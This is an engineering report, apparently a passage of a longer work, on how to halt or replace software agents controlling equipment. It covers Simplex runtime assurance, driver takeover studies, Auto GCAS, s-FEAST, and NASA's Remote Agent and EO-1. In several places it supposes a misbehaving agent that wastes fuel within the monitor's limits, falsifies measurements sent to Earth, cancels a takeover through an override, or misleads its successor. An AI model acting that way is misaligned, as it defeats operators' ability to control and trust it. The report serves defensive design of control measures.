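The onboard successor in the battery example is much simpler than the agent it replaces. Lui Sha made this a general principle in a 2001 paper on the Simplex architecture. Engineers often guard against software faults by writing several different versions of the same program. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary named after Sha's paper, reports Sha's view that how much the versions differ matters less than having one simple, reliable component that can perform the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the architecture as combining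 two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

Simplex has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the equipment and performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, can take over from it. A monitor decides which of the two has control. Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. Related designs have flown on fighter aircraft, where they pull the plane up automatically if it is about to hit the ground, and on NASA's EO-1 satellite, where layers of simpler software ran beneath the planning agent.

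The monitor uses the *recoverable set*, which contains every state of the equipment from which the simple controller can bring it back to normal without breaking a safety limit on the way. Whenever the complex controller proposes a command, the monitor predicts the state that would follow and lets the command through if that state is in the set. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once, while the equipment is still in a recoverable state. The monitor can make this check without working out what the complex controller should do.

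A vehicle driving towards a wall is a one-dimensional example. Its simple controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops in *v*²/(2 × 4) = *v*²/8 metres, so a state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, that distance is 50 metres.

Switching at 50 metres would be too late if the monitor checks only every half second. Suppose the vehicle is just over 50 metres away at one check, and the complex controller then accelerates at its maximum of 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the vehicle has covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 metres per second. It now needs 55.1 metres to stop but has less than 40, so it hits the wall at about 11 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. The monitor must assume the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check, and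 switch while 10.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres remain.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Distance at which to switch (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| 30 | 112.5 | 135.4 |

Real equipment has more dimensions, and engineers can usually only estimate its recoverable set. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system around a neural network that balances a pole on the end of a motor-driven arm. The state **x** consists of two angles and their rates of change. The team calculated a matrix *P* such that the simple controller should be able to keep the pole from falling whenever **x**ᵀ*P***x** is below 1. The monitor therefore only has to track this one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and rises as the pole gets closer to falling.

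When the number reaches 1, the simple controller takes over, and the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1. Without that gap, control could flip back and forth many times a second. In one test, someone pushed the pole hard and it began to lose balance under the network's control. The simple controller steadied it, and the network then resumed control. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest command took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

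Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor checks the present state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle throw the pole past the point of recovery. They accepted this because the computer didn't have time to run predictions, and because their estimated set was much smaller than the real one. No command caused such a failure in their experiments. That may be good enough for a laboratory pendulum, which somebody can set upright again, but it is hardly good enough for a spacecraft.

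A more cautious estimate also gives a smaller set, so the monitor intervenes sooner and the complex controller is used less. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce this loss on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The complex controller was a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation. Before the robot moved, the team calculated how far off course it could be and still recover under each simple controller, for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the results for the curvatures ahead, so it does not apply the limits for a hairpin on a gentle bend.

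Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot several simple controllers, which differed in settings such as speed and how far ahead they looked. The monitor lets a command through if any of these controllers could recover from its result. If none could, the controller that passed the previous check takes over. During a recovery, the robot can switch to another simple controller only if that one recovers faster, which limits the number of handovers. When the team injected faults, the robot stayed within its limit. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

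The guarantee holds exactly only for the equations the team used to calculate it. In simulations with those equations, predicting one step ahead was enough. The team used more realistic simulations, which included effects the equations left out, to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict, and then compared the result with the physical robot.

Jäger and colleagues considered two other arrangements. A safety filter leaves the complex controller in charge and changes each unsafe command as little as possible. But the filter may not calculate the change in time, and near a safety limit it may switch on and off so rapidly that it wears out the motors. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the simple one as danger approaches. But the commands can cancel out, so if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mixture drives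 straight into it.

Neither arrangement takes the equipment away from the complex controller. Simplex does, but usually only for a while. A temporary takeover is suitable when a robot run by a neural network loses its balance after a push. But an agent with a wrong goal would misbehave again as soon as it regained control, so a person should have to approve the return. Nesti and colleagues built this requirement into a small rover, which stays still after an emergency stop until its operator acknowledges the stop. They also ran the neural network and the safety software in separate compartments of one computer. The program that divides the computer can shut down a compartment that behaves abnormally and restore it from a clean copy. Once a successor is in control, operators can kill the agent at any time, so they can copy its memory first.

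*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes what to do, but its power to affect the equipment depends on the monitor. This partly solves the problem of telling an agent's good commands from its bad ones. If the probe's agent ordered an unexpected firing, the monitor would only have to check that the successor could still turn the panels to the Sun afterwards, not judge whether the firing was a sensible way to stop a spin.

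An agent can do a lot of damage within that limit. A hundred pointless firings would run down the fuel, yet the craft may still be recoverable after each one. Designers can count fuel as part of the state, so that the monitor intervenes before the tank falls below what the successor needs, but by then the agent may have wasted everything above that reserve. The monitor would also not detect it if the agent sent false measurements to Earth, because this would not affect the craft's power or position. Simplex protects only what its designers included in the recoverable set, so operators still need other ways of detecting misbehaviour.

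### What the successor needs

A successor must be able to sense the equipment's condition and control the equipment without going through the agent. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, only the safety software connects directly to the motors and the LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The neural network has its own camera, but it receives the LiDAR distances from the safety software and sends its motor commands through it. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safety software limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it.

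In tests, the team drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the limits prevented a collision. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between LiDAR readings. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the network could command. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the safety software slowed it and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

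The rover's successor does not use the camera, partly because interpreting images well tends to require another learned component. Such a component is harder to avoid when distances alone are not enough, for example when a car has to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to faults that affect all the learned components together. It extends Simplex to perception by having learned and safety components cooperate. Cooperation may reduce unnecessary takeovers, but designers must then ensure that a misbehaving agent cannot use it to mislead its successor.

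The successor also needs up-to-date information about the equipment. On a wet surface, the vehicle approaching the wall might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. A monitor set for 4 would still switch to the simple controller at 65.4 metres, and the vehicle could hit the wall at almost 15 metres per second even if that controller worked perfectly. Jäger and colleagues deal with changes in the path by measuring its curvature as the robot drives, but their calculations cover only the range of conditions they chose beforehand.

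In the industrial pairs that Johansson and colleagues describe, the backup resumes from the last state that the primary sent. This works well if the primary loses power, but if it has been using a wrong model of the plant, the backup inherits the mistake. A simple successor can avoid much of this problem by taking new measurements. For example, it can use a light sensor to find the Sun and point a spacecraft's solar panels, without any record from the agent. Other facts are harder to measure, such as which thruster valve sticks or which battery cell has failed. Designers could keep these in a short, separate record that the agent can read but only engineers or a trusted program can change.

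Finally, the successor has to be competent at the duties. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats it as fundamental to Simplex that the two controllers need not have equivalent functions. This is why the simple one can be simple, but it also means that some work stops. The rover's safety software can slow the rover or stop it, but can't drive it to the end of the corridor. For a probe, the losses might look like this:

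| Duty | What a simple successor could do | What the mission loses |
|---|---|---|
| Power | turn the panels towards the brightest light | precise pointing of instruments |
| Heat | run each heater from a thermostat | careful rationing of power |
| Radio contact | listen through a wide-beam antenna | fast transmission of data |
| Entering orbit | carry out an engine burn planned in advance | corrections for late changes |
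| Landing among boulders that nobody has mapped | nothing adequate | the landing, and probably the craft |

The first three duties are enough to keep the craft alive, and none of them needs much intelligence. Landing is different because the designers may have installed the agent precisely to choose a clear spot among boulders. Early in the descent, a simple successor could still fire the engine and climb back to orbit. Once the lander has burned too much fuel for that, it has left the recoverable set. A monitor that followed the Simplex rule would take control just before this point, so the craft would be safe but would never land.

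Giving the successor more skills would enlarge the recoverable set. It would also make the successor harder to verify and, if it used the same kind of learned software as the agent, more likely to share the agent's faults. Jäger and colleagues used several simple controllers that each cover part of the range. This avoids some of the difficulty, but only if some simple method works in each situation, and there may be no simple method for handling unmapped boulders. In that case, the designers have to give up the landing or let the agent continue past the last point of recovery, after which halting it would probably mean losing the craft.

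## Experiments on taking over control

To check whether a takeover fits within the time to harm, engineers need to know how long each step takes. Most measurements of people come from car drivers, because partly automated cars already rely on a human to take over. When the automation reaches its limits, the car may sound a warning, show a message or vibrate, and the driver has to resume steering and braking.

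### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a participant in a driving simulator might read or watch a film while the automation drives. Then a warning sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 91 metres in that time.

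Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest coming from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of these averages was 1.45 seconds, which doesn't show how much individual drivers varied. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, report that individual times are skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average. In one study of non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers who are slow to take over matter most because they are the most likely to crash.

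Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
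| A warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of warning each come from five studies or fewer. The effect of holding a device is better supported. Other research suggests that this effect is so large because moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Tasks that involved only listening or thinking had no significant effect on the average time, and age had no consistent effect.

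Drivers tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can react from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment by Wu and others that gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds of warning. The average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Most of the extra warning therefore became time to deal with the hazard, with about 0.9 seconds left after the shortest warning and about 12 after the longest.

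Researchers' recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given that long still have a poor understanding of the traffic around them. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning was, on average, 6 seconds longer than the mean takeover time. Drivers warned much too early may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

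These results depend on something driving the car until the driver is ready. In most of the experiments the automation does this, and it may also slow the car down. Operators who halt an agent because it is misbehaving cannot leave it in charge for another ten seconds, so the driver gets no warning time unless a second program holds the car in its lane.

### Touching the controls and controlling the car

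Researchers disagree about when a takeover has happened. Some count it as the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the driver's first deliberate input, which experimenters usually identify by a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10% of its travel. They chose this partly because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into place varies little between situations, so it is not a good measure of how hard the takeover was.

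A driver's deliberate input may still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that drivers under heavy mental load, or with little time, sometimes responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving too hard. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, since people react fastest in emergencies.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined what happens after the driver has control. It used 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled their own speed and steering, but the drivers were supposed to keep watching the road, and many took over without any warning. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged, typically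 by less than a tenth of a second.

Wang and Zhou judged the danger by *time to collision*, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the gap was still closing when the driver gained control. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing-gap conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and that about a quarter were still unresolved after five.

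The drivers had not necessarily done anything wrong. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. The driver brakes, and the closing speed falls by 3 metres per second every second. The gap shrinks by 16.7 metres before the car stops closing, which leaves 3.3 metres. But the time to collision keeps falling for the first 1.8 seconds, to about 1.5 seconds, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. To make the time to collision rise immediately, the driver would have to cut the closing speed by more than 5 metres per second every second.

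The recordings also cannot show what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. But they show that the recovery step can take about as long as the reaction that most experiments measure, even for drivers who were already supervising the car. In the slowest quarter of cases, the recovery step took much longer.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may feel less pressure to react quickly. But other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. In 92 of the studies, each participant took part in more than one condition, and practice can cut about a second from the average takeover time. The averages also usually excluded drivers who never reacted.

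Takeovers in real cars can be much quicker. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, less than half the figure from the experiments. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than someone reading in a simulator, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators probably correctly show which conditions slow drivers, even if the times are wrong.

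A more serious limit is that an average reaction time does not give the probability that a takeover succeeds. That probability depends on rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which an experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers will almost never include. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe warning time.

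### Programs that take over from pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter aircraft runs in the background while the pilot flies. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot and pulls it up. This is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. According to Defence Blog, a military news site, the system needs no action from the pilot, so it also works when the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot resumes control.

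The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to develop the system. Its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and later saves may have raised that total. AFRL attributes 75% of deaths in F-16s to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. But the 98% figure is the developer's own estimate, and checking it would require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent as well as its saves.

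The pilot can override Auto GCAS, which is sensible when the pilot is more trustworthy than the system, for example if the system misjudges the terrain. If a misbehaving agent were flying, it could use the same override to cancel the takeover, so designers who copied the system for an agent would have to give the override to someone else.

Auto GCAS needs to make only one manoeuvre and leaves the rest of the flight to the pilot, so an unconscious pilot still has to wake up in time to land. Garmin's Autoland can land the aircraft itself. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when a twin-engine turboprop lost cabin pressure. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious throughout, but they chose to let the system finish the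 flight because of ice, cloud and mountainous terrain. One landing is not enough to establish how reliable the system is, and the pilots were there to take over if it failed.

### Finding a fault while heading for a collision

Auto GCAS and Autoland take over aircraft that can still respond to their commands. A successor on a spacecraft may lack reliable information about which parts still work, because the agent's records may be wrong and there may be no time to ask operators on Earth. In *Online Tree-based Planning for Active Spacecraft Fault Estimation and Collision Avoidance*, Ragan, Rivière and colleagues (2024) tested s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree Search), a program that tries small movements to determine which parts still work.

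Their spacecraft was a robot in a laboratory at Caltech, the California Institute of Technology. Air bearings held it just above a very flat floor, so it glided with almost no friction and kept moving until a thruster or an obstacle stopped it. The team set it drifting towards a model comet, which it would hit within seconds unless it acted. They disabled both of its retro thrusters, which slow it down, and gave the program no information about which parts had failed.

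Safe mode would not help here, because a craft on a collision course is in danger even if its power and temperature are perfect. Waiting for evidence is also dangerous, because a dead thruster behaves exactly like a healthy one that is switched off. A program that only monitors the craft therefore cannot detect the failure until the craft tries to brake.

Suppose the craft is 10 metres from the comet and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. With working retro thrusters, it can stop in 4 metres. If those thrusters have failed, it must first turn round to brake with the others. If turning takes 4 seconds, it needs 8 metres in all, so it must test the retro thrusters within the first 2 seconds. If it waits until it is 6 metres away, which would leave enough room if the retro thrusters worked, it will discover the fault too late and crash.

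Ragan's doctoral thesis, *Planning for an Uncertain Future* (2025), explains how s-FEAST chooses its tests. The program starts with a list of possible faults, all equally likely, and keeps a separate estimate of the craft's position and motion for each, because a strange reading could come from unexpected movement or a faulty sensor. Suppose there are 40 possible faults and a particular thruster is dead in 10 of them. If the program fires that thruster and the craft moves as it should, those 10 become much less likely.

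Before firing a thruster, the program simulates many possible futures. Each begins with a thruster command, followed by possible sensor readings, and branches again at the next command. The program favours commands that would do most to narrow down the fault. It carries out only the first command of the best plan, then updates its probabilities and plans again. On the robot, it had 0.78 seconds for each round of planning, enough to simulate about 85 futures.

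Ragan's scoring rule prevents the program from trading safety for information. In a plan with *K* steps, each safe step scores between *K*/(*K* + 1) and 1, depending on how much it reveals about the fault, and each unsafe step scores 0. With four steps, a fully safe plan scores at least 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while a plan with one unsafe step scores at most 3.

A step counts as safe if the craft has at least a 90% chance of staying clear of the comet and the walls. The program estimates this from 100 sample positions that fit the available information. It accepts the step only if the average clearance is at least about 3.16 times the standard deviation, so an average of 2 metres allows a standard deviation of up to 0.63 metres. This rule holds whatever the shape of the distribution, which is useful when an unknown fault could send the craft in several directions. For a normal distribution, 1.28 standard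 deviations would be enough, so the program rejects some safe steps.

In the laboratory, the robot turned, identified the two failed thrusters and avoided the comet. A version that sought information without regard to safety hit the comet.

Ragan compared s-FEAST with four other methods, simulating the robot 1,000 times with each. Every trial began with the robot 10 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. Two of the alternatives are standard safety methods that act on the single most likely fault, and only one of them plans more than a step ahead. The third, a greedy method, picks the most informative movement that looks safe for the next step, and the fourth moves at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stayed safe to the end.

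| Method | Both retro thrusters dead | Retro thrusters weakened by 80%, forward thrusters stuck on at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Safety only, one step ahead | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Safety only, several steps ahead | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Greedy testing | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random movement | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The two methods that considered only safety failed for the same reason as in the braking example. They made no tests, so they didn't learn of the fault until they tried to avoid the obstacle. In further trials, the craft started at rest with randomly chosen faults, and these two methods identified the fault only about 20% of the time. Greedy and random movement identified it about as well as s-FEAST did, but stayed safe in only about 17% of trials.

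In one simulated run at 2 metres per second, s-FEAST began steering to one side of the obstacle before identifying the fault, which it did at the third step. The craft then needed seven more steps to turn and stop. If the craft had gone straight until the diagnosis was certain, it would probably have crashed.

These results are much better than the alternatives but poor by the standards of a real mission. The robot's computer could compute about 85 futures per step, which in simulation kept the craft safe only about two-thirds of the time. Even with 200, the craft was lost in 15 to 22% of trials. The 90% requirement applies to each step separately, so meeting it does not guarantee 90% over a whole run. None of these methods reaches the 97.5% required in the earlier cost example.

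The program also cannot identify a fault that its designers left off the list, and it assumes that the fault stays the same during testing. An agent that is still running could violate that assumption by issuing its own commands, so operators would have to cut the agent off from the thrusters first. A successor could then use similar tests to learn which thrusters work without relying on the agent's records.

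In Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ragan describes s-FEAST as an emergency response that takes over the spacecraft's computing power when something goes wrong and returns control once the danger has passed. He does not expect it to run a whole mission.

### Human and machine successors compared

Programs usually react faster than people. The safety software on the rover that Nesti and colleagues built began stopping it within a tenth of a second, while drivers in the experiments took almost three seconds to begin steering or braking. But the advantage shrinks when a program has to work out what is wrong. s-FEAST needed 0.78 seconds to plan each movement and several movements to find the fault, so its diagnosis took about as long as a driver's reaction.

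A program can only do what its designers prepared it for. Auto GCAS can pull an aircraft up but not land it, and Autoland, which can land, cannot carry out a fighter pilot's mission. Such narrow competence can still be enough if the successor keeps essential equipment running. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) reports an October 2026 simulation of a crewed lunar habitat in which the harm came from agents switching life support off. People can improvise when something unplanned happens, provided they have the skill and enough time. Practice helps with both, and Zhang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into preparing and training drivers than into inventing new kinds of warning.

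A person and a program taking over control also start with different information. A person who was reading when the warning sounded has to look at the road, work out what the other cars are doing and find out what the automation was about to do. A pilot who misreads the situation can make it worse, as happened on Air France flight 447 after its autopilot disconnected. A program that has been running in the background already has current measurements, but it may misinterpret them in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

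This supports the arrangement in the probe's battery example, where an onboard program takes over first and engineers follow at the next radio contact. The engineers then avoid the worst problem in the driving experiments, where people had seconds to understand a situation that was still changing.

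## Software agents flown on spacecraft, and how they could be switched off

NASA has given software agents control of working spacecraft on at least two missions, the probe Deep Space 1 in 1999 and the satellite EO-1 from 2003. Each agent ran on top of ordinary flight software that could keep the craft running without it, and engineers could shut down either agent by sending a command. Neither agent endangered its spacecraft, which nobody could have reached to repair, but each made mistakes that led people to take over some of its duties.

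### How Remote Agent worked

Deep Space 1 was a probe for trying out new technology, including an ion engine and an agent called Remote Agent. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives examples of these goals, such as determining the craft's orbit for an hour every day and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The agent controlled the engine, the camera, navigation, the direction the craft pointed and some of its power switches.

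It had three main programs. The *planner* turned goals into a schedule. Its model of the craft included the rules that determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids and that the camera had to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner scheduled a turn before each picture. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

The *executive* carried out the plan. It split each activity into commands, sent them one at a time and checked the results. If the plan required a device to stay on for an hour and the device shut off early, the executive turned it back on.

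The *diagnosis program*, called Livingstone, compared the executive's commands with the sensor readings and looked for a state of the spacecraft that would explain both. Suppose the executive switches on a device and a sensor reports that it is still off. Either the device or the sensor may have failed, but if the device is drawing current, the fault is probably in the sensor. Livingstone could then recommend a repair. If no repair would allow the plan to continue, the planner made a new one.

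Every message between the agent and the flight software passed through the RAX manager, a program within the flight software. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), the manager ended the experiment by cutting off the agent's communication and then stopping its program, so the agent lost access to the equipment before it stopped running, much as a computer cluster fences a suspect machine. A single command could disable the agent, either from the ground or from the craft's fault protection, the onboard functions that respond to faults without waiting for Earth. Nayak and colleagues think this helped persuade the mission's managers to let the agent fly.

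An agent can also do harm by using up memory, processor time or radio capacity that the flight software needs, even if it sends no bad commands. The team tested this by having the agent run a script that consumed all three. To guard against bad commands, engineers reviewed what the agent did in normal test runs, and a program checked its commands against the mission's operating rules.

### The engine that stayed on

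The agent took control on Monday 17 May 1999, and the planner soon worried the team by trying and abandoning far more options than it had in ground tests, although conditions were supposed to be practically identical. The team let it continue, and it produced a correct plan. The file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. If the team had halted the agent for behaving unexpectedly, it would have halted a healthy one. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrust autonomous systems.

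The agent then responded to a simulated fault, in which a camera appeared to be stuck on, by making a new plan that left the camera running. It photographed the asteroids, turned the craft and started the ion engine. Early on Tuesday, the executive stopped issuing commands. The Remote Agent team was monitoring the experiment around the clock, and at about 7 a.m. it realised that the agent had not commanded the engine to shut down.

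The agent had not crashed. Its components sent regular "I'm still alive" messages, and the data reaching Earth indicated that everything was healthy except the execution of the plan. A backup like those in refineries, which takes over when such messages stop, might never have been triggered. The team could recognise the failure because it knew what the agent was supposed to do next, having produced a file before the flight that predicted the agent's commands. However, one of the team's displays showed the plan's progress incorrectly because it couldn't handle missing data.

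The team did not halt the agent immediately because the spacecraft was safe and the operators wanted to avoid doing anything that might destroy evidence of the fault, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, a public diary of the mission (Rayman, 1999). They sent commands asking the agent for more information about its state, and some of the answers helped to identify the cause. A radio signal took more than 13 minutes to travel to the craft and back. The operators stopped the experiment late on Tuesday afternoon, and the operations team, which had handed over control on Monday, took it back.

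This delay was possible only because the time to harm was long. With only three hours of battery left, the operators would have had to give up most of their investigation.

When the agent turned the engine on, it also issued a back-up command to turn it off, and according to Rayman this command shut the engine down. The shutdown therefore did not depend on the operators acting quickly. The leftover command was useful here because the agent could no longer turn the engine off itself, though leftover commands can also be dangerous. Designers could copy this by requiring an agent to store the command that ends a risky activity before it begins the activity. The flight software would have to keep that command if the agent stopped. Operators would also need to take care when clearing a misbehaving agent's queue, because deleting everything would delete the shutdown command too.

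JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from one of the two NASA centres that developed the agent, credits Remote Agent with diagnosing its own problems and suggests that this ability helped when the engine stayed on. According to the engineers' reports, however, people found the fault using information from the agent. The agent's diagnostic component, Livingstone, covered faults in the spacecraft's equipment, but this fault was in the agent's executive.

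### Restarting an agent with a known fault

The executive ran several tasks, called threads, and the computer switched between them. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain how this can go wrong in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Thread A might check for new events, find none and prepare to sleep until one occurs. If the computer then switches to thread B, and B signals a new event, the signal does not wake A because A is not yet asleep. A then goes to sleep and waits for a signal that B has already sent. If B is meanwhile waiting for A, neither can continue.

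The programmers had left out a *critical section*, a piece of code that the computer must finish before it switches threads. Putting A's check and sleep inside one would have prevented the problem, because no other thread could have run between them.

The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of ground testing. But 300 hours without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, the agent would have had an 18% chance of failing in the 20 hours between when it took control and when the team discovered the problem. The tests also did not include the conditions that triggered the fault in flight.

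Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that explores every order in which the threads can run. Building a simplified model of the code took them about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one more week. The agent's developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the errors that the model checker revealed. Checking the whole executive this way might have prevented the failure in flight.

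By late Tuesday, the Remote Agent team had identified the missing critical section and soon had a correction ready. Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour experiment to complete its remaining objectives. The mission's managers approved the experiment but refused to install the correction, because the team had not had time to test it properly. They considered the original fault very unlikely to recur in six hours. One failure in about 320 hours of running suggests a roughly 2% chance. If the fault did recur, the team had a procedure for achieving most of its objectives.

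The managers could accept the unrepaired agent because its fault depended on a rare coincidence of timing. If the fault had been a mistake in the agent's reasoning, it would probably have recurred after the restart.

On Friday, the restarted agent dealt with three more simulated faults. Rayman describes how it reactivated a failed electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and stopped relying on a thruster that was stuck closed. The agent met all its test objectives, but another real fault occurred during the run. The agent never received a message confirming that the ion engine had obeyed a command, and it correctly stopped the starting procedure. From then on, its record of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm, but a successor that relied on that record would have had the same wrong information.

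### The layers beneath the agent on EO-1

Engineers added an agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, to the EO-1 spacecraft, which was already observing the Earth under human direction. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes how the agent analysed images on board and could choose new targets. If it found a volcano erupting, for example, it could schedule more pictures without waiting for instructions from the ground.

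The agent had two main layers. CASPER, the planner, scheduled observations and radio contacts and could revise its plan over tens of minutes. SCL turned each activity into commands, checked that they were safe to send and responded to problems within seconds. A program called the flight software bridge passed SCL's commands to the satellite's original flight software. That software treated them like live commands from the ground, and its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from either source.

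This arrangement gave operators several of the milder interventions as well as a way to kill the agent. SCL could refuse a single activity in CASPER's plan. The bridge could block all the agent's commands while the agent kept running, or shut down part or all of the agent. The flight software's tasks had priority over the agent's for processor time, so a busy agent could not easily keep the software that would replace it from running.

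Suppose the agent has switched on Hyperion, an instrument that records many wavelengths of light, and someone kills the agent five minutes later. Hyperion risks overheating if it stays on for more than 19 minutes, so something must switch it off within the next 14 minutes. In the safety analysis by Tran and colleagues, each layer has its own safeguard.

| Layer | Safeguard against leaving the instrument on | After the agent is killed |
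|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | check beforehand that a switch-off command follows in time | the planned command may never be sent |
| CASPER | schedules switching on and off as a pair | gone |
| SCL | measures the time and switches the instrument off | gone |
| Flight software | fault protection shuts the instrument down | still works |

The flight software therefore switches Hyperion off. It also starts a shutdown if the instrument's temperature exceeds the maximum. Nobody killed the agent at such a moment in the incidents that Tran and colleagues describe, so this is how the design should work, but it has not been tested in flight.

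Controllers on the ground could not reliably do the same job. A satellite in low orbit typically has eight chances for radio contact a day, or one every three hours on average. If controllers killed the agent during a contact, they could switch off Hyperion before the satellite went out of range. But if the agent stopped between contacts, the 14 minutes would probably run out before they could reach the satellite.

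Leaving the agent running and blocking its commands at the bridge would not help Hyperion either. SCL would still detect that the instrument had been on too long, but the bridge would block the command to switch the instrument off. Shutting down only CASPER would leave SCL's safeguard in place, so it would be the better choice if operators distrusted the planner but not SCL.

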